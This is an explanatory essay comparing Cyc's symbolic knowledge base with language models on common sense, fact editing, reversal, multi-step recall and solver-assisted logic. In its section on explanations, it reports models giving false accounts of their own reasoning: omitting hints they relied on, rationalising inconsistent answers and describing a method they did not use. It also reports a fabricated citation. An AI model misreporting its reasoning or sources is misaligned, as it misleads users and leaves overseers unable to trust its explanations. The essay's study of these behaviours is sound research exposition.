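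Text questions test only what a model can put into words. Much of a person's physical common sense is practical, such as knowing how hard to grip a wet glass. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars as a notable exception. Some of this difficulty comes from motors, sensors and control, so it is only indirect evidence about what language models know. But it does mean that good scores on written questions about objects are not enough to show that a machine could handle them.

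ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a model can discover the rules of small interactive games by trying things, without instructions. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In September OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The model's score depends heavily on the software that connects it to the games. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the test's organisers, ARC Prize, who gave the model 63% with the standard setup and 99% with a new adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra raised the standard score to 70.3% in November. Both standard scores are far above what any model achieved in March. But the games are designed to need little everyday knowledge, so the scores are better evidence that the models can learn unfamiliar rules than that they have the common sense Cyc's staff wrote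 down.

Common sense also includes recognising when you don't know something. Lenat and Marcus wrote that a trustworthy system must have an accurate idea of its own knowledge and must not present wild guesses as confidently as well-supported answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures one part of this with difficult factual questions. It takes the questions a model didn't get right and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

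The leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures leave out the questions a model answers correctly, so a model that gets more right can have a higher rate and still make fewer mistakes overall. The models also ran at different effort settings. But a range from 4% to 59% suggests that learning from text doesn't make frequent guessing inevitable, and that developers can do a lot to reduce it.

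### Missing knowledge or unreliable use?

These results may mean that language models have largely acquired common sense but do not always use it. If so, a model that fails a puzzle should usually answer correctly when asked directly about the fact it overlooked, and a small hint should often be enough to correct it. Failures should also become rarer with each generation of models, including on puzzles that were unpublished when the model was trained.

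The other reading is that models lack something people have, perhaps a working picture of the situation that they can check an answer against. On this view, they do well when a question resembles familiar text and badly when the resemblance is misleading. Developers could correct the models' answers to each famous puzzle, but the latest models would keep failing new puzzles with misleading wording at about the same rate. Scores would also fall whenever someone reworded a test without making it harder for people.

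The evidence supports the first reading better as a description of what models know. ChatGPT had already said that Romeo kills himself, and the Claude models could explain why the car had to go to the car wash once they knew where it was. GPT-3 could write millions of everyday statements that people accepted. The pairs in which RoBERTa ignored the crucial word and the number of models that chose to walk support the second reading. Those failures were mostly failures to use knowledge at the right moment, which was also hard for Cyc's inference engine.

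A better experiment would give a model and a large group of people the same puzzles, written after the model's release, under the same conditions. The researchers would then test the model separately on every fact needed for each answer. If new models kept failing the puzzles but got all the facts right, adding more assertions of the kind Cyc's staff wrote would probably not help them much. If they also got the facts wrong, they would still lack some of the common sense Cyc was meant to supply.

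## Does explicit symbolic knowledge differ materially from what a network learns?

A language model can store a fact and still fail to use it, possibly because of the form in which it stores the fact. Cyc stores "Paris is the capital of France" as a single line that a person can read, cite or delete, whereas a language model stores it in parameters that also support many of its other abilities. People have argued since the 1980s about whether this difference matters, and researchers can now measure part of what is in dispute.

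### What counts as explicit

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum argued for what they called the Explicit Knowledge Principle, that an intelligent program must hold a large part of what it knows as explicit statements. They accepted that a program might also keep faster, compiled copies, but thought it needed the explicit statements because nobody can be sure in advance how it will use a piece of knowledge, or what someone will later want to add to it. If each rule is a separate object, the program can also have rules about its rules, which help it to find mistakes, generalise and draw analogies. Cyc uses such rules to choose between conflicting defaults.

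The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example of knowledge that isn't explicit. Someone said that a chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The program did tend to do that, but none of its instructions mentioned it. The tendency came from many other rules working together, so a programmer who wanted to remove it had no single line to change.

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, suggested a different test of explicitness in 1990, based on how much work a system must do to extract the information. The numeral 5 represents the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125", which needs a calculation. Explicitness also depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of five can skip the calculation. In the strict version of the test, information is explicit only if the system can extract it in a fixed amount of time.

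The two tests can give opposite results. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in a fixed number of layers, however many other facts it has learned, so by Kirsh's test the fact is fairly explicit for the model. A conclusion that Cyc needs a hundred steps to derive is only implicit by the same test, even though each premise is written as a separate statement. From here on, "explicit" means stored as separate statements that someone can read, cite and change one at a time, as it does for Lenat and Feigenbaum.

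By that definition, a sentence in a language model's prompt is explicit too. A language model can therefore have the same fact both in its prompt and in its weights, and many of the experiments below compare the two forms.

### John loves the girl

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the most influential argument that networks lack something symbols have. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* criticized connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a neural network. Their argument started from the way logic uses the parts of a sentence. "Mary went to the store" follows from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" because the longer sentence contains the shorter one, and one rule covers every sentence of that form. In the networks they had in mind, a unit for "A and B" would activate a unit for "A" only because training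 had linked the two.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that human thought is systematic. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A traveller with a phrase book, by contrast, could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. If thoughts had no parts, people should have similar gaps in what they can think. They don't, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts are built from reusable parts. They were prepared to bet that animal thought is systematic too, and that no animal could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but be unable to learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

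Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that a network can represent parts without giving each one its own unit. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, did this with tensor products. The method gives each word a vector, and also each role a word can play. Here is a small invented example, which leaves out the verb:

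```
John = (1, 2)      agent   = (0.6,  0.8)
girl = (3, 1)      patient = (0.8, -0.6)
```

To make John the one who loves, the network multiplies each number in John's vector by each number in the agent vector, which gives a table of four numbers. It makes the girl the patient in the same way and adds the two tables:

```
John as agent     girl as patient     sum
0.6   0.8         2.4  -1.8           3  -1
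1.2   1.6         0.8  -0.6           2   1
```

No single number in the sum stands for John, but the network can recover the agent by multiplying each row by the agent vector and adding. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and these two results form John's vector. The patient vector recovers the girl in the same way. "The girl loves John" uses the same four vectors in a different arrangement, so a network that can represent one sentence can represent the other.

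Smolensky's vectors encode the structure of a sentence, but Fodor (1997) objected in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that only the vector exists in the network, so the parts it encodes cannot cause the network's next step. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this poses for connectionists: a network that cannot explain systematicity is a poor theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of symbols is no alternative to symbols.

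The second half of the dilemma matters for psychology, but much less for this comparison. If a network trained on text developed reusable internal symbols, it would have done so without anyone writing them, which Lenat had thought impossible. Language models can also easily identify who loves whom in a sentence they are given. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted systematicity to follow from the design of the system, whereas a language model has to learn it and may do so only in some cases.

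### Renaming every concept in Cyc

Critics of symbolic AI had the opposite worry, that a symbol such as `Dog` has meaning only for the person reading it, not for the program. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues misled themselves with the names they chose. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his example of a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead, and then trying to convince people that it understood anything. *Truly Part of You*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, repeats another of McDermott's examples, in which a program's statement that happiness is a state of mind looks less wise if "state of mind" is renamed G1073.

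Suppose someone did this to the whole of Cyc and replaced the name of every concept and predicate with an arbitrary string:

```
(isa Fido Dog)          (G07 G31 G52)
(genls Dog Mammal)      (G11 G52 G68)
```

If the renaming is consistent, including in the code of the specialised reasoners, the program reaches the same conclusions by the same steps, because an inference engine only checks whether two symbols are identical. Where it used to conclude that Fido is a mammal, it now concludes `(G07 G31 G68)`. Even questions in English would still work, as long as the entry for "dog" in Cyc's dictionary now pointed to `G52`.

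After the change, however, Cyc's staff could no longer read an assertion, notice that it was wrong or decide where a new one belonged, because readability depends on names that only people use. The program could still cite and delete assertions as before, since they would still be separate objects.

Suppose someone deletes the English dictionary as well. *Truly Part Of You* points out that deleted names "don't grow back". A network of two or three symbols about happiness could equally be about apples, but Cyc's 30 million assertions are much harder to reinterpret. A code-breaker could start from the numbers, perhaps with the kinds of thing that have four of some part, and use those to identify other symbols. The code-breaker would already have to know about dogs to recognise the symbol for them. And if everything Cyc held about two rare beetles were the same except for their names, nobody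 could tell from the assertions which was which. AM similarly gave its new concepts machine-made names, and Lenat renamed one of them after recognising it as the prime numbers.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Harnad proposed connecting the basic symbols to the senses. A system that had learned to recognise horses and stripes could then learn what a zebra is from a sentence describing it as a horse with stripes. Lenat and Feigenbaum had written that metaphors ultimately rest on bodily primitives such as pain, cold, up and down, but in Cyc `Pain` would be a constant like any other.

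The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised a related objection in a 1991 reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He argued that what a representation means depends partly on how a system uses it and on the system's situation, so the formal sentences in an encyclopedia don't fully determine their own meaning. Cyc did have some connection with the world through its applications, although people had made that connection. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, its symbols for heart valves determined which patients' records a researcher saw.

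Language models pass McDermott's test because they never had suggestive names. Pietsch mentions that the word "induction" is token number 14355 in GPT-2. If someone shuffled all the token numbers before training, the model would learn just as well, since it learns about a word only from how people use it.

This does not solve Harnad's problem. A model trained only on text has a much larger dictionary but still no sensory data about horses. Pietsch argues that if developers choose the training text well, the causal structure a model finds in it corresponds to structure in the world. That can explain why a model is often right about horses, but the correspondence exists only because the people who wrote the text had seen horses. Many current models also train on images, which supplies part of what Harnad asked for.

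McDermott's warning now applies to research on language models, because researchers choose the names they give to a model's features. Lindsey and colleagues tested the label "Texas" as McDermott would have wanted. They replaced the Texas features with the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Anyone who describes a model as "understanding" or "reasoning" needs a comparable test.

### Changing one fact

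One way to test whether a system stores a fact separately is to change the fact and see what else changes. If a country gets a new prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the prime minister?" should change too, but the names of the country's rivers should not.

Cyc handles a changed fact well when the other affected answers are derived from it. If someone changes the assertion that names the prime minister, the engine can derive the new prime minister's spouse from a separate assertion about who that person married. Cyc also records which premises its stored conclusions depend on, so it can withdraw a conclusion when a premise no longer holds. But if a staff member had entered the name of the prime minister's spouse by hand, somebody would have to find that entry and correct it. Lenat and Marcus add that a trustworthy system should sometimes tell people that it has retracted an earlier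 answer. They note that people are bad at this and accumulate stale conclusions as they age.

Researchers have tried to make the same kind of change inside language models. ROME, a method Meng and colleagues published in 2022, could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It finds the pattern that a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network receives for "Eiffel Tower". It then slightly changes the layer's parameters so that this pattern produces a vector that leads to "Rome", while other patterns produce nearly what they did before.

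An edited model mostly fails to apply the new fact to questions that depend on it indirectly. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues used MEMIT, a successor to ROME, to edit facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model then gave the new answer to more than 90% of direct questions about the edited facts, but to only about 8% of the indirect questions. Before the edits, when the old answers were still correct, it had answered about 43% of those indirect questions correctly. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits in the same year and found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the model's parameters.

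Even the success on direct questions may have been an artifact of the tests. Wanli Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that editing methods that scored around 97% on the usual tests scored only 38.5% under realistic conditions. The usual tests fed the model parts of the correct answer while it was producing its own.

GPT-J is very weak by current standards, but the 2025 result suggests that newer models have the problem too. It seldom affects users, because developers usually supply new facts through the prompt or a web search. It matters more to anyone who wants to remove a fact from a model, since adding a sentence to the prompt leaves the old fact in place.

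### Using a fact in reverse

Cyc can use an assertion in either direction. From `(biologicalMother TomCruise MaryLeePfeiffer)`, it can find Tom Cruise's mother or Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, depending on which name the query replaces with a variable.

Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other, a failure they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Celebrities' names appear in far more text than their parents' names, which might explain the gap, so the researchers also trained models on invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. After training on sentences that put the description first, GPT-3 gave the right name for 97%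 of the descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of the names.

The way a transformer stores facts helps explain why it can learn a fact in one direction but not the other. Suppose a neuron's first vector matches "Tom Cruise" together with "mother", and its second vector points towards "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Asking who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is produces a different pattern, so that neuron does not respond. Another neuron would have to store the fact in reverse, and training on the first sentence does nothing to create one. Facts stored this way are like separate entries in a phrase book, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no mind could resemble.

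But the gap is in the model's memory, not its ability to handle the relation. When Berglund and colleagues put the original sentence in the prompt, the models could reverse it. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind confirmed this in 2025. Models reversed facts almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost always failed when they had learned the same facts through further training. Lampinen's group partly fixed this by having a model write out what followed from the facts and adding those sentences to the training text.

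Next-token training causes this problem, so current models should still have trouble with obscure facts that their training text gives in only one direction. But they have more ways to work around it, such as listing likely actors and checking each one's mother. People have a milder form of the problem and find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. Logical inference can also be slow to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product can take far longer than the time available for a query.

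### Combining two facts

Gemma 3 4B often correctly identified a US city's state but still failed to name the state's capital. A model's training data might mention Dallas and Austin in the same sentence, so Mikita Balesni and colleagues studied this kind of failure with invented facts. They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on facts such as that one made-up person is married to another and that the second was born in a certain city. When asked for the birthplace of the first person's spouse and required to answer immediately, the models did no better than chance. They could answer if they first wrote down the spouse's name, or if both facts were in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training.

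A likely reason is that a transformer goes through its layers only once for each token. If it identifies the spouse in layer 20 but the spouse's birthplace is stored in layer 15, it can no longer look up the birthplace. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this in 2024 by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one. In up to two-thirds of the cases that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy led to the correct answer. Cyc's assertions have no such order, and its search can reuse a conclusion as often as time allows.

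Newer models do much better. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models on two-step questions about real facts, again without letting them write anything before answering. GPT-4 answered about 10% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-step questions Gemini 3 Pro scored 34%, and on four-step questions every model was at or near chance. Most users never run into these limits because current models normally write out their intermediate steps.

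The structure of Cyc's inference engine doesn't limit how deeply it can reason, but the engine can run out of time before it reaches a conclusion.

### Asking the same thing differently

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer to two wordings of one question. They wrote alternative phrasings for 38 relations, such as where a company has its headquarters, and found that Google's BERT models gave the same answer only about 60% of the time. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changes to a prompt's format, such as its spacing or punctuation, could move Llama 2 13B's score on a task by as much as 76 percentage points.

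Current models are far more stable, but the same wording can still produce different answers, as the car wash question did. Part of this variation comes from the random choice of tokens, which developers can switch off. The rest comes from the model, which processes different vectors when a question is reworded.

Cyc should give the same answer whenever it has the same query, knowledge base and time limit. This isn't a clear advantage for logic, because somebody first has to do the hard part of turning each English question into CycL, and two people may turn the same question into different queries. A fair comparison would start both Cyc and the language model from English, and Cycorp has not published one.

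### Giving the true reasons

Lenat and Marcus put explanation first among the 16 abilities they wanted in a trustworthy AI. A user should be able to keep asking why until the system reaches basic truths, and should learn where each piece of knowledge came from. They describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT cited an article in a real journal and named people who had published there, but the article did not exist.

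A language model's explanation of its own methods can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, but those steps can omit something that influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

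METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued later that year that these hints were too easy, because a model can follow a professor's suggestion without working anything out. When METR made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hints. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model could not have got the answer without it.

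Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for false reasons without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and whether the second is further south than the first. Some models consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments had to be a rationalisation. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This fault had almost disappeared in the better models of 2025, but failure to mention hints remained a problem in the same version of Claude.

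Putting facts in the prompt helps a language model update, reverse and combine them, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons the model gives are the ones it used. Chen's hints were in the prompt, and the models used them but left them out of their explanations.

When Cyc derives a conclusion from assertions, the steps in its explanation are the ones that produced the answer. This advantage is limited because Cyc also uses specialised reasoners, which are programs whose inner workings are not assertions. If one of them returns a result, the explanation may record only which reasoner supplied it. Checking further requires reading the code, and the way a thousand such programs work together on a problem may be too complex for any one person to understand.

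### What hand-written logic handles badly

These tests favour Cyc because they concern facts that are clearly true or false. Much of common sense is vaguer. Suppose a knowledge base holds that a man of 190 cm is tall, and that any man one millimetre shorter than a tall man is also tall. Both statements seem right, but after 500 steps the program concludes that a man of 140 cm is tall. Making the second rule true only by default doesn't help much, because no single step is an obvious exception. Any cut-off the staff chose would be arbitrary. A language model instead gives "tall" a probability that can fall gradually as height decreases, without anyone choosing a cut-off.

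Exceptions cause a related problem. Someone writing a rule that a car starts when the driver turns the key might add exceptions for a flat battery or an empty tank, but would not think to add McCarthy's well-known example, a potato in the exhaust pipe. Cyc can use this exception if someone enters it, or derive it if it has rules about blocked pipes and engines. A language model may find the connection without such rules, because it has learned from a great deal of text about engines, blockages and practical jokes.

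Similarity is also hard to write down as rules. Lenat and Marcus imagine a newly discovered invertebrate called a dwim, which has eight legs. People expect the next dwim to have eight legs, but not to be in the same place as the first. To make the same predictions, Cyc needs a rule that species generally determines anatomy, and must not have a similar rule about location. A network generalises from similar cases without being given such a rule, but it can generalise too far, as models probably did with the car wash.

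The greatest difference is in understanding ordinary language. To show how much knowledge reading requires, Lenat and Feigenbaum used the lead story from the *Wall Street Journal* of 7 April 1987. Texaco had lost a ruling in its legal battle with Pennzoil, and the Supreme Court had dismantled its protection against a crippling bond, which pushed the company to the brink of bankruptcy. A reader has to recognise that the battle, the dismantling and the brink are metaphors. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program would need an immense knowledge base before it could read the news. Language models learned to read such sentences from similar ones, while Cyc never learned to read them with its hand-written templates and grammars.

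### Which differences come from the form of storage?

The experiments suggest that if someone translated a few thousand of Cyc's assertions into English and put them in a language model's prompt, the model could reverse and combine them well, and its answers would mostly reflect a correction to any of them. The model would still be a neural network without an inference engine, so the trouble with editing, reversal and two-step questions comes mainly from storing facts in parameters rather than from using a network to reason.

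The two forms of storage still differ in kind in how individual facts can be inspected and removed. Cyc can list every assertion that mentions France, report who entered each one and delete exactly one of them. Nobody can do this with a model's parameters, because a fact may not be stored in any one place and a single sentence of training text may change billions of numbers. The reversal curse is close to a difference in kind too, since a model learns an association in one direction, while an assertion in Cyc can be queried from either side.

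The other differences are mostly matters of degree. Language models' two-step recall rose from about 10% to 60% within three years, and their answers now vary much less with the wording of a question. Cyc also has gaps, because it has to find an argument within a time limit.

Grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, depends on the whole system. Neither a line of CycL about horses nor a parameter in a network is connected to actual horses by itself, but either kind of program can take input from a camera or a hospital database. Both can also use current information, which a language model can look up and Cyc's staff can enter.

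Getting the true reasons for an answer also depends on the whole system, but better storage helps less with this. A person can read every fact in a prompt and still not know which ones the model used, or whether it relied on something in its parameters instead.

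## What is gained by joining language models to logic?

If a language model only translates a question and a logic program does the reasoning, a person can see which premises led to the answer. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus proposed joining Cyc to language models, partly for this reason. Other researchers have joined language models to other logic systems and tested the results.

### Sixteen requirements and five proposals

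Lenat and Marcus listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. Four are kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction, analogy and abduction. The system should also explain its answers, weigh arguments on both sides, revise its conclusions when it learns something new, consider context and recognize the limits of its knowledge.

The system should understand the logic of ordinary sentences. It should know that "Every Swede has a king" means Swedes share one king, but "Every Swede has a mother" doesn't mean they share one mother. It should also handle nested attitudes, such as what Ukraine hopes the US believes about Putin's plans. It should judge what the person it is talking to already knows, and follow ethical principles that everyone affected can inspect. Finally, it needs enough speed for the task, enough skill with language and physical objects, and broad knowledge.

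Many of these match features that Cyc already had, such as defaults and microtheories, which is unsurprising in a list that Cyc's founder helped to write. But Lenat and Marcus also admitted that Cyc's knowledge, its English and its speed were often not good enough. They suggested five ways in which Cyc and a language model could help each other:

- **Checking.** Cyc would look for false statements in the model's answers, and each system would try to argue against the other's claims.
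- **Training data.** Cyc would derive millions or billions of statements that people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. Developers would train models on them.
- **Translation.** The model would turn English sentences into draft CycL, and Cyc would correct the drafts.
- **Inference.** Cyc would work out new consequences of what the model and its user had said.
- **Explanation.** Cyc would look for a chain of reasoning to support a claim, and record where each premise came from.

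The translation proposal addresses the problem that kept Cyc from learning by reading. Lenat and Marcus describe asking GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" touched a blue object in the capital of France on a day in September 2022. The result looked nearly right at first, but it said that the date touched the object, used several wrong predicates and had no term for "you". Lenat and Marcus still hoped that repairing such a draft would be easier for Cyc than translating the sentence from scratch. Cyc could also help train the model, because it can turn its own assertions into English, producing sentences already paired with the correct CycL.

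For the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc had already done something like the fifth proposal, but with statistics instead of a language model. A database linked patients' genetic mutations to their diseases, but many of the correlations were coincidences. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each one. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

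Lenat and Marcus gave no measurements for any of the five proposals. Nobody, including Cycorp, seems to have published a test of Cyc working with a language model since then. The most similar system is one that Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, describe as a first step. When their hand-built language analyser encounters a word or concept it lacks, a language model proposes an entry, and the program checks the entry against its ontology.

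Some researchers still want a new resource like Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), whose authors include the former Cycorp researcher Michael Witbrock, argues that gaps in knowledge still hold back language models and robots.

### Translate first, then deduce

Most systems that join a language model to logic work in roughly this way:

1. The model translates the facts, the rules and the question into a formal language.
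2. A solver, which is a program for exact logical reasoning, derives the answer.
3. If the solver cannot run the translation, the system sends its error message to the model, which tries again.
4. The model or a simple program puts the result into English.

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, built an early system of this kind with four solvers for different types of problem. In one of their puzzles, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. She does not download the Netflix show *Black Mirror*. The task is to determine whether *Black Mirror* is popular.

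GPT-4 translated each sentence into logic. In simplified notation, the first rule became:

`bingeWatch(karen, X) if netflixShow(X), popular(X)`

The rest is deduction. Karen does not download *Black Mirror*, so she does not binge-watch it. She would binge-watch it if it were popular, so it is not popular.

Pan and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4 reasoning step by step in English. The scores below don't include any corrections GPT-4 made in response to error messages. When a translation would not run, the system used GPT-4's step-by-step answer instead.

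| Test | Step by step | With a solver | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (simple deductions about invented characters) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (deductions from stated facts and rules) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO (expert-written problems in natural English) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| AR-LSAT (puzzles from a law school entrance exam) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

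The solvers raised the average from 69.6% to 74.5%. They helped more on problems that needed more steps. On ProofWriter, their advantage grew from 7% on questions that needed no deduction to 39% on those that needed up to five steps.

At one extreme in the table, the law school puzzles, two-thirds of the translations would not run, so most of the answers came from GPT-4's ordinary reasoning. When a translation ran, the answer was right 60% of the time. At the other extreme, PrOntoQA, every translation ran and the solver followed its rules exactly, so the wrong answers must have come mainly from bad translations. GPT-4 did much better on that test without the solver.

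Better translation into logic improves reasoning. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) describes a method that builds each formula as a tree of logical parts instead of letting the model write it freely. With models of up to 27 billion parameters, the method improved the reasoning results of a system like Pan's by 31%.

Even a small model can translate simple problems into logic well. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry that used a 4-billion-parameter model to translate syllogisms, short arguments such as "All dogs are mammals, all mammals are animals, so all dogs are animals." The entry got 95.3% of them right but came 19th of 35. When the organisers used several languages and mixed in irrelevant premises, it scored 84.9% and came fourth of 15. Some of its rivals may have used logic too, so the rankings are not a comparison of solvers with plain language models.

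*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) directly compares solvers with step-by-step reasoning in English. Solvers helped with constraint problems, in which a program has to try an arrangement, reach a contradiction and go back, perhaps many times. Reasoning in English was better for problems that needed few deductions or depended on something unstated. Most common-sense questions are of this second kind.

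### A valid proof from a wrong translation

A solver can reason perfectly and still give a wrong answer if the translation it receives is wrong. Suppose GPT-4 had translated "if and only if" in Karen's puzzle as a one-way rule, that she binge-watches every show she downloads. The formula would run without an error message. But the solver could no longer conclude anything from the fact that she does not download *Black Mirror*, so it would answer that the show's popularity is uncertain. *FOL-Proof* (2026) makes the general point that adding a solver moves the problem to the translation stage.

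Real translation errors are often just as small. In one of Pan's examples, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and put two people in the wrong order. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes a model that writes `like` in one formula and `likes` in another. A solver treats these as two unrelated predicates, even though a person would read them as the same relation.

Error messages do not catch most of these mistakes, because the faulty formulas are still well-formed logic. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests a system that translates English into temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. The system's formulas passed every automatic check 86.2% of the time, meaning that they were grammatical and were true in some cases but not all. Only 27.8% of all the formulas had the intended meaning, so at least two-thirds of those that passed were wrong.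 The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 15.4% right. Newer models would probably do better, but the automatic checks would still miss the same kind of mistake.

Even a correct final answer does not prove that the translation was right. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that a model can reverse a "greater than" sign without changing the solver's verdict. For example, if the question is only whether Ann could be older than Bob, the answer is yes, and it is still yes if the sign is reversed.

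Another language model can check the translation, but it also makes mistakes. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to find premises that other models had invented, mistranslated or left out. They then reviewed 50 of the more suspicious cases by hand and found that Claude had missed an error in six.

Common sense adds a further difficulty because everyday questions, unlike logic puzzles, leave most of their premises unstated. In the car wash question, a model could translate the goal as being at the car wash, and a solver could then prove that walking achieves it. The proof would be valid but would lack the premise that the car has to be there too. A model that added this premise would probably have given the right answer without a solver. Pan and colleagues left common-sense problems to future work because the rules behind such problems are often complex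 and ambiguous.

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (2025) describes a different design, in which the logic uses the language model's knowledge while its rules of inference stay sound. The model could supply some of the missing premises, but even sound rules can lead to a false conclusion if one of those premises is false.

### Learning rules with a language model's help

The systems above apply rules that somebody has already stated, whereas inductive logic programming has to find the rules among a huge number of candidates. A language model could reduce the search by predicting which candidates are most promising, so that those are tested first.

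*Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) tested GPT-4o and four weaker models on 105 artificial problems. The predicates and objects had meaningless names such as `p3` and `c65`, so the models could not rely on familiar words. Each model proposed a set of clauses, a Prolog interpreter tested them, and the model could use the results to revise its proposal, so the models had some help from logic even in this test.

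The researchers scored each set of clauses from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to sets that covered most of the positive examples and few of the negative ones. The larger models were competitive with Popper, especially when the data contained many errors. But GPT-4o's score on one type of problem fell from 0.75 to 0.22 as the researchers increased the errors and gaps in the data from 10% to 30%.

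The models struggled most with long chains of relations, although these were the simplest type by the researchers' measure and among the easiest for Popper. The researchers removed recursive rules from the models' proposals before scoring them, so the study cannot show how well the models learn recursion.

Stronger models have since done much better on other problems. ALBI, the system in which Benterki and colleagues replaced Popper's constraint solver with a language model, works as follows:

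1. The model receives the background knowledge, all the examples and a list of permitted predicates, and proposes three hypotheses.
2. Prolog tests each hypothesis against every example.
3. If none is correct, the system tells the model whether the best one was too general or too specific and shows it some of the examples it got wrong.
4. If a clause covers some positive examples and no negative ones, the system keeps it and asks for further clauses to cover the rest.

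Benterki and colleagues tested ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 problems from Popper's own test collection. The problems included short list-processing programs, the rules of games and patterns in arrangements of shapes. All three versions solved every problem, as did Popper. ALBI needed an average of 1.4 to 1.7 rounds, compared with 6.8 for Popper. But it took an average of 334 to 1,632 seconds per problem, depending on the model, while Popper took 82.

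ALBI's main advantage was that it needed less guidance. With Popper, somebody had to set limits in advance on the number of variables, conditions and clauses. In one problem, a language model used a test for whether two things are different, although nobody had listed it among the permitted predicates. This let it find a short solution in four rounds, while Popper took 26.

The models may have seen some of these problems during training. To make the problems harder to recognise, the researchers replaced every meaningful predicate name, such as `parent`, with a label such as `p1`, much like the renaming of Cyc's concepts. All three versions still solved every problem, although the average rose to between 1.9 and 2.6 rounds. The meaningful names therefore helped the models but were not necessary.

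Prolog checked which hypotheses fitted the examples, and its results guided the model on the 40% of problems that took more than one round. But it could not protect against poor examples. In a problem with no negative examples, GPT-5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into an incorrect one that still passed every test. The study did not test the models without Prolog, so it is unknown how much Prolog contributed.

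### Inventing and naming concepts

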